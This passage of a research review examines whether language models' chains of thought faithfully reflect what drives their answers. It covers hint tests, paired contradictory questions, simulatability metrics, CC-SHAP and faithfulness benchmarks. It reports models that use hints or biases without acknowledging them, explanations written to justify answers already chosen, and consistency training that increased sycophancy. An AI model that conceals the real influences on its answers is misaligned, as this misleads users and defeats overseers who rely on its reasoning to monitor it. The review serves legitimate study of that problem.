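| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

In an extreme case, the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained hint-related words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 final answers did. Qwen3.5-27B used such words in its reasoning but not in its final answer in only 19.6% of cases.

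The keywords can match by accident. For example, the phrase "consistent with the data" would count as a reference to the consistency hint. Accidental matches are more likely in the reasoning, which often runs to thousands of tokens, than in a short answer. "Professor" and "expert" are less likely to appear by accident, and with the professor's hint the share with a match only in the reasoning is lower, at 38.7%. The difference between the reasoning and the answer is therefore probably real but smaller than the overall figures suggest.

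Young writes in *Lie to Me* that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement in their outputs. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to pick one option, and a reply with only a letter and a short justification leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements. Users of hosted models often see only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning.

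### Contradictions without a planted hint

Hint tests use prompts that few people would write. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the correct answers are No and Yes.

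Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, often giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered No to the second question in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, the stated reason was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but if the model relied on the second one, it should have appeared in the answers to the first question too.

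The researchers built 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and other subjects, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

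The last two conditions are meant to separate systematic bias from ordinary mistakes. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified.

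Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is compatible with its 25% acknowledgement rate in the hint test because the figures have different denominators. Arcuschin's group divides by all pairs, including the great majority where no bias changed the answer, while the hint-test rate counts only cases where the hint apparently changed it. A model could therefore be influenced rarely and still almost never mention the influence when it occurs. The paired questions also detect only biases strong enough to produce opposite levels of accuracy.

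Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions could also come from faithful reasoning, because reversing a question may change which facts the model recalls. A model might recall one release date for a film when its title comes first and another when it comes second. The researchers doubt that this explains all the contradictions, because the errors lean in a consistent direction and the model's internal activations partly encode that lean before it starts to reason. This evidence makes rationalisation more likely in general, but it can't establish why the model contradicted itself on a particular pair of questions.

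### Four requirements for an explanation

Barez's group takes results like these to mean that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They set out four requirements:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the conclusion. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced a step with its opposite, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Their example is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt falsely says that the sides add up to 32 and the model copies this without mentioning it, the stated steps are not the real reason.
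- **Completeness:** the chain discloses every critical cause, though not every computation.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic.

Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then describe all four properties, including soundness, as jointly necessary. The first claim is better. If a model miscalculates 5 − 2 as 4 and writes down 4, its chain of thought is wrong but may be a faithful account of the mistake.

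To find out how researchers use chains of thought, the group collected 1,000 papers on the subject from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the chain reflecting the model's real computation. Another 15.2% only presented the chain to readers as an explanation. Relying on the chain to be faithful was more common in papers on medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous robots and vehicles (14 of 37), but not noticeably so in law and finance (3 of 13), though these groups are small. The survey also measures only what authors assumed, and some of their systems may have produced faithful reasoning.

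### Is an omission unfaithful?

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any readable account leaves out most of the computation, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may still correctly describe the part of the reasoning it covers.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the chains in kept cases did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to those chains. Replacing the chain with filler changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% for Llama 3.2 3B on one set of science questions. With FUR, which makes a model forget one reasoning step at a time, at least half of Llama's testable chains contained a step that affected the answer. The results varied a lot. For Gemma 3 4B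 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, filler changed none of the 83 answers in cases where the chain did not mention the professor's hint.

Passing these tests shows that the answer depended on the chain or on facts stated in it, but not that the omission was harmless.

The same problem affects Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis, which measures how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the reasoning. For all three small models, putting a chain that never mentions the professor after the plain question still raised the probability of his option. So the reasoning affected the answer and wasn't merely a justification added afterward. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect, through the reasoning, was larger when small black squares marked the suggested option.

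One of their examples shows how a hint can affect a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. After the hint, the model treats an electrical path as a physical path that nothing may block, and this misreading leads it to the hinted option. A reader would conclude that the model had misunderstood the question. The misreading did contribute to the answer, but the hint probably caused the misreading, and the reader has no way of knowing that.

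### Reading sixteen chains instead of one

Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is that models will often mention the hint if they get more attempts. Their measure, faithful@k, starts with *n* chains for one question, all ending in the hinted answer. If *c* of them acknowledge the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains does so is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

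averaged over the questions. With *n* = 10, *c* = 2 and *k* = 4, there are 210 ways to choose four chains, and 70 of them miss both acknowledgements. The result is 1 − 70/210 = 0.67, compared with 0.2 for a single chain.

With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava argue that extra samples would not help if the model were genuinely unfaithful, so the rise suggests that the written reasoning is incomplete.

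However, sampling more chains will produce a rise at almost any acknowledgement rate above zero. If each chain independently has a 10% chance of acknowledging the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A user normally reads only one chain, which in this example has a 90% chance of leaving the professor out. The paper's abstract also attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment increased the number of chains, not their length.

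Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are selecting lucky runs. If acknowledgements were random, they argue, the curves should rise similarly for every hint. For most of their models, however, the curve stays almost flat under the metadata and black-square hints. This suggests to them that the type of hint determines whether the model can produce an acknowledgement at all.

A simpler explanation for the flat curves is that the rates are very low. On ARC-Easy, Gemma acknowledged the metadata hint in 10 of 2,282 kept cases, or 0.4%. At that rate, 16 independent chains would include an acknowledgement only 7% of the time. If a flat curve indicates genuine unfaithfulness, as their argument implies, most of their models were unfaithful about two of the three hints.

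Their judge is another weak point. On 100 chains that the researchers labelled by hand, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the acknowledgements it reported were not real, and it missed most of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the overall rate, since the judge reported about 14 acknowledgements and the researchers found about 16, but they can inflate faithful@k, which needs only one positive result. The judge wrongly found an acknowledgement in about 11% of the chains without one. If such errors were independent, a model that never acknowledged the hint would score above 0.8 at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their filler and FUR tests on chains without any hint-related words, and the conclusions held, but they report no such check for faithful@k.

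The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought need not report every computation, and they cite the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and they consider the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence.

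Researchers still disagree about whether a short explanation can reasonably leave out the hint. In the cases kept for analysis, the hint changed the answer, noise aside, so it is hard to see how an explanation of that answer could omit it. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission doesn't make the rest of the chain false. A low acknowledgement rate is good evidence that readers will miss influences of this kind, but weak evidence that the written steps played no part in the answer.

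### Hints that take some working out

The hints so far name an option, so a model can follow them without mentioning them. A hint can also require calculation. For example, the prompt might say that the number of the correct option is the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4. The product is 391 and the remainder is 3, so the hint points to C. A model that can't do this calculation internally has to write it out to use the hint, so a reader will see it.

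METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in August 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it counts as unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites this work and a study by Scott Emmons and colleagues to support the claim that models are more likely to report their reasoning faithfully when they need it to reach an answer. This matters for monitoring because many harmful things a model might do would take more planning than copying a letter.

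*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment with arithmetic hints on eleven models and adds four other kinds of complex hint. Models tended to write out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it without doing so. The researchers don't have a firm explanation but suspect that later stages of training reinforce the habit. They didn't tell the models to conceal anything, so the result may not hold for a model that has a reason to.

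Whether using a hint requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models could solve the study's logic puzzles in one step, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B had to write out their reasoning for the harder ones. No model needed written reasoning to use the professor's opinion as a hint, and fewer hints will require it as models learn to do more without writing.

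## Whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers

A chain of thought that mentions the professor can still misdescribe his influence on the answer. For example, it might attribute the answer to trust in Stanford professors when the model follows any opinion in the prompt. This explanation would pass the hint test. A stricter test checks whether the explanation predicts what the model would do in other cases. A person or a second model reads the explanation, predicts the model's answer to a changed question, and scores a point if the prediction is correct. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation supports these predictions.

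### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because people in Morocco seldom eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

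Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of changed questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer. Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would get 50%. Explanations that people rated as more plausible did not have higher precision.

Precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader may predict many answers without it. Later studies therefore subtract the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide by the room for improvement:

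$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a model answers B to the temple-mound question after the professor favours B. A predictor sees this prompt and answer, then predicts the model's answers to four changed prompts. It does this with no explanation, with the response that defers to the professor, and with the textbook response about Hohokam maize.

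| Changed prompt | Model's answer | Prediction, no explanation | Prediction, deferring response | Prediction, textbook response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No professor | A | B | A | B |
| Professor favours A | A | A | A | B |
| Professor favours C | C | B | C | B |
| Passer-by favours B | B | B | A | B |
| **Accuracy** | | **0.50** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

The deferring response has a gain of 0.25 and a normalised gain of 0.5. The textbook response has a gain of −0.25 and a normalised gain of −0.5, so the predictor would have done better without it. The deferring response was wrong to give the professor's standing as the reason, because the passer-by case shows that the model follows passers-by as well.

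### How much explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions describe a person and ask for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The second question in each pair uses another record from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features. This avoids the medically impossible patients that automatic edits can create.

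Explanations raised the accuracy of five predictor models by an average of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them. The normalised gain ranged from 11 to 36.5%. Even a perfect predictor couldn't reach 100%, because models sometimes change their answers between runs. For Qwen3-32B, the ceiling was about 78%, and the measured gain was about 36%.

About 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

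Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help more than another model's by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the replacement explanations still achieved about 88 to 95% of the gain. Another capable model can therefore provide most of what helps the predictor after seeing only the question and the answer, so a positive gain is weak evidence that an explanation describes the model's computation.

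The gain from explanations also depends on the predictor. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. People also predicted better with explanations. On one set of yes-or-no questions, however, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 0.405, below chance, probably because judges could decline to guess. If so, part of the gain may come from explanations making judges more willing to answer.

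### Predictors that ignore the explanation

A predictor can also score well by answering the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, for example one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Without examples or explanations of the classifiers' behavior, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

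One remedy is to rename the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that the predictor needs the explanations to know what the classes mean, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the original names. Poché and colleagues created one that only links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It beat all the real concept-based explanations, even though it contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

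Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without explanations from its accuracy with them gives the gain due to the explanations. A small gain can result from a poor explanation or from a predictor that didn't use a good one, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

The same test works for attribution scores once they are put into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares such explanations with rationales that models write themselves. For questions about a passage, naming only the most influential sentence gave the predictor a clearer signal than naming both that sentence and influential words. Using a language model to make the explanations more fluent did not necessarily make them more useful.

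### Comparing what explanations cite with what changes the answer

A simulatability score doesn't identify what an explanation left out. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) look for these omissions directly in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picks the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swap the candidates' genders, it picks the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cite age, skills and character but never gender.

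Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. The researchers compare each concept's effect on the answers with how often the explanations say or imply that it mattered.

The effect of a concept *C* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities for the changed questions *x*′ and those for the original *x*:

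$$CE(C) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x'} \sum_y P(y \mid x')\,\ln\frac{P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here *m* is the number of changed versions. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If removing the professor's opinion lowers the probability of B from 0.62 to 0.27, with A as the only other option, his opinion has an effect of 0.25. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and the citation rates. To get steadier estimates, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that shares information across similar concepts and questions.

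One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | Effect, GPT-3.5 | Cited, GPT-3.5 | Effect, GPT-4o | Cited, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The men's tasks | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Wealth had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers, but the model never cited it in its explanations. When the question mentioned wealth, GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and said that the question was ambiguous. When it didn't, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. This explanation seems to have hidden the influence of safety training.

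The next table shows the overall scores for 30 questions of each kind, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the table can't show which of these older models was most faithful. A model can also score high despite a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question even though it hardly ever mentioned wealth, the second-largest influence on its answers. The individual omissions are more useful than the score. On one medical question, Claude's explanations never cited the patient's mental status, which had the largest effect, but always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller one.

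Changing one concept at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out. Redundant concepts seem to have no effect, so an explanation that correctly cites them gets a lower score. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mishandle correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once.

### CC-SHAP

Another approach compares the words that influenced the answer with the words that influenced the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, call their version CC-SHAP. It computes Shapley values for the words of the prompt twice, first for the answer and then for each token of the explanation. Let *a*ᵢ be word *i*'s share of the influence on the answer and *b*ᵢ its average share of the influence on the explanation's tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

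$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

CC-SHAP runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the professor's sentence has 0.8 of the influence on the answer and the rest of the question has 0.2. CC-SHAP is 0.35 if their shares of the influence on the explanation are 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.99 if they are 0.7 and 0.3. The method needs no edited prompts and works both for chains of thought and for explanations written after the answer. On one dataset, the averages for eleven models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 for chains of thought, so there was little agreement between the influences on the answer and those on the explanation.

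An explanation can score high on CC-SHAP and still be unfaithful, because CC-SHAP does not take the explanation's content into account. For example, the professor's sentence might lead the model both to answer B and to write a paragraph defending B. CC-SHAP would then be high because the same words influenced both, even if the paragraph never mentions the professor.

Agreement isn't necessary for faithfulness either. If the user asks for an explanation that a child could understand, that instruction affects nearly every word of the explanation but may have no effect on the answer. CC-SHAP would then be low even if the explanation were accurate. The measure is better for finding cases worth examining than for deciding whether an explanation is faithful.

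### Asking the model which words mattered

Asking the model for its own attribution scores would take much less computation. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model classifies "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and identifies "boring" as an important word. A researcher can check this claim by removing the word.

Two early studies tested models' self-reports this way. In 2023, Shiyuan Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score how much each word in a film review mattered. In removal tests, its scores did about as well as leave-one-out and LIME, although the methods often gave high scores to different words. In 2024, Andreas Madsen and colleagues found that the faithfulness of self-reports depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues later had models rank parts of a longer context, the rankings were less faithful than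 MExGen's.

The seemingly much worse result in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (June 2026) comes from a different kind of test. Zhou, Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain another model, a BioLinkBERT classifier that judges whether clinical studies are methodologically rigorous. GPT-4o could mask any tokens it chose and see how the classifier's output changed. After ten rounds, it scored each token.

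A deletion test measured the change in the classifier's probability, counting changes in the predicted direction as positive. The average change was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, but only 0.025 and 0.029 for two versions of the GPT-4o procedure. GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with those of the other two methods, which correlated with each other at 0.37.

This result is surprisingly poor, because the procedure began by masking every token separately, which put the leave-one-out results in GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o nearly always defined importance as the change in probability, so it could have copied those numbers. The experiment suggests that GPT-4o was bad at turning a long list of measurements into scores, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o can tell which words influenced its own answers.

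### Training models to explain themselves predictably

If researchers can score explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour, they can also train the model to improve that score. In February 2026, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did so with cues that include the Stanford professor:

1. Run the model on a question with the cue and again without it.
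2. Show a second model, the simulator, the cued prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, use the chain as a positive example. If it is wrong, use it as a negative example, and have the model rewrite the chain until the simulator succeeds, for up to ten attempts.
4. Train the model to make the positive examples more probable and the negative ones less probable, then repeat.

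For a positive chain and answer with probability *p*⁺ and a negative pair with probability *p*⁻, the loss is

$$L = -R\,\log p^+ - \lambda R\,\log(1 - p^- + \varepsilon)$$

The weight *R* depends on whether seeing the chain helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing only the answer. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

The training rewards the model for accurately reporting whether the professor changed its answer, not for ignoring him. The main measure is therefore the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies as influenced, and the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. A model that always reported the professor's influence would score zero, because the second rate would be zero.

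With gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, a test of logical entailment, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the chains of thought. The training also worked for kinds of cue it hadn't included, and it beat every prompting method by at least 25 points, including one that described the test to the model.

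The gains were much smaller for some kinds of change. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on questions changed in ordinary ways, such as asking for the least instead of the most. This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the chains did not cause the improvement. Training on cues didn't transfer to these questions, or vice versa.

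A proposal from August 2026 generalises the idea. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train models on the relations between answers as well as on single answers:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n)\bigr]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, 𝓛 is an ordinary training objective, and φ is, for example, 0 if the answers *y* to the prompts *x* are consistent and −1 if they are not. Without 𝓛, a model could satisfy φ by answering B to everything. One version of φ requires the same answer whether or not the professor gives an opinion, and another requires the model's description of itself to match its behaviour.

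A model can satisfy the second version by correcting its description or by changing its behaviour. If it says it defers to professors but does so only half the time, it could become consistent by always deferring. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

### Passing the test without describing the computation

Training on any of these measures may produce explanations that pass the test without describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model copies the last letter it sees before the question, and in every training example that letter comes from the professor. The explanation "I followed the professor" then correctly predicts all of those answers, although the model would have copied the letter from anyone. The trained model could also learn a rule for writing explanations, such as naming the cue as the cause whenever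 its answer matches the cue but looks wrong. The model could follow this rule without access to what caused its answer, and its explanations would usually be right.

Hase and Potts's results on new cues count against simple memorisation, but the weak results on opposing cues suggest that their model did not learn to report influences in general. A more favourable possibility is that, because a chain of thought can help produce the answer, training it changes the computation until the description becomes true. Measuring the simulator's accuracy can't distinguish this change from a learned rule.

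*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models before and after training, using five simulators that ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations from before training did not make the simulators more accurate. Those from after training helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because many of their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were false. Developers who tested with only a weak simulator would have seen only the improvement.

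## How well the tests of written reasoning work

To check a test of written reasoning, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. For attribution scores, Chan and colleagues paired real scores with random ones and counted how often a test rated the real ones as more faithful. This method doesn't work for written explanations, because random text isn't an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) change the model's knowledge instead.

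### Same answer, different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer No to the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the Berlin copy but not to the London copy, and the reverse is true of the explanation that names London. Both explanations are false and about equally fluent, so plausibility doesn't distinguish them.

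Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which a metric *F* gives the higher score to the explanation that fits the edited model *M*:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F_M(u) > F_M(v)\bigr]$$

Here *Z* is the set of pairs, *u* is the explanation that fits and *v* is the one that doesn't. If a metric run on the Berlin copy gives the Berlin explanation 0.6 and the London explanation 0.4, that pair counts as correct. Random guessing would have an average accuracy of 0.5 across the pairs.

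In the main experiments, the edit is simply a statement of the new fact in the prompt. There are four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** questions like the one about Paris.
- **Analogy:** "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" France, either because both cities are capitals or, in a model with a different French capital, because both are cities in those countries.
- **Object counting:** two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The count is still two for a model that classes countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
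- **Multi-hop reasoning:** questions that need several facts, one of which the researchers change.

The study tested seven metrics on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of them, from Lanham and colleagues, edit the chain of thought. Simulatability and CC-SHAP compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. CC-SHAP appears twice in the table because it also works for explanations written after the answer. The seventh metric, counterfactual edits, inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Each cell gives the score for Qwen, then for Gemma.

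| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
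| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

No metric was significantly better than chance in every case. Paraphrasing came closest. All eight of its scores were above 0.5, five of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.609. No metric significantly beat chance on multi-hop reasoning.

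A score near zero means that a metric rarely distinguishes the two explanations, not that it rates the wrong one higher. Simulatability and counterfactual edits give coarse results, so the explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced early answering to a yes-or-no result, its score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.752 to 0.030.

The poor results from the four reasoning edits are also partly to be expected, because the edits measure whether a model depends on its written reasoning, and a model can depend on a chain that doesn't match what it knows. A chain that names London as the capital of France supports the answer No just as well as one that names Berlin, so a model that follows its written reasoning will depend on either. The filler-token edit compares both explanations with the same row of dots, so it only measures which explanation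 shifts the answer's score more. That may be why it scored 0.824 on one model and 0.280 on the other.

The method also depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. The explanation that fits the edited model should have the lower perplexity under that model. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but it did less than half the time on the analogies, probably because the new capitals contradict very well-known facts. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on the analogies is therefore hard to interpret, because if an edit failed, the explanation counted as faithful may not have been faithful.

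### Labels from people who read the reasoning

Edited models provide known answers for artificial cases. For ordinary chains of thought, *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at the ICLR conference in 2026) used human readers. Its more than 1,000 chains come from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions cover logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biology (HLE-Bio, part of a very hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam).

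Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the chains in three rounds:

1. Each expert independently decided whether a chain was faithful, how confident they were and, if it was unfaithful, which steps were to blame.
2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or lacked confidence, and worked out a list of eight warning signs.
3. They checked each other's labels against that list and discarded the cases they still couldn't settle.

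The warning signs fall into two groups. About 42% of the unfaithful cases were post-hoc reasoning, where the steps seem to justify an answer the model had already chosen. About 58% were spurious chains, where the steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common single sign was a skipped step, at 24%.

The experts' final agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.81 and 0.97. They reached it after discussing the hard cases, so it doesn't show how often two people would independently reach the same verdict.

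Shen and colleagues then compared eleven detectors, including methods that edit the reasoning, methods based on token probabilities, and LLM judges. A judge that assessed the whole chain usually did best, but on Gemini's biology answers it had an F1 score of 42.5, compared with 66.7 for removing steps. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags).

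The judge generally did worse on GPT-4o mini and Gemini than on the two small open models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. Some of the gap may come from the F1 score, which falls when fewer chains are unfaithful, even if the detector works equally well. A detector that flags 80% of unfaithful chains and 20% of faithful ones has an F1 of 0.76 if 40% of the chains are unfaithful, but 0.44 if only 10% are. The stronger models had fewer chains labelled unfaithful, and random guessing usually scored lower on them as well.

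### Unfaithful reasoning or just a wrong answer

In July 2026, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi reanalysed the released data in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and sorted the chains by whether the answer was correct.

| Answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 |

In the released data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) led to wrong answers. The benchmark's paper instead reports 204 unfaithful chains with wrong answers and 185 with correct ones, a share of 52%, so the 69% may not hold for other versions of the labels.

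Because of this concentration, any signal that detects wrong answers will also seem to detect unfaithful reasoning. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of the share of unfaithful chains it flags and the share of faithful chains it leaves unflagged. Flagging every wrong answer flags 233 of 340 unfaithful chains (0.69) and leaves 682 of 963 faithful ones unflagged (0.71), for an AUROC of 0.70. Nobody can use this as a detector, because it requires the correct answers, but a serious detector ought to score higher.

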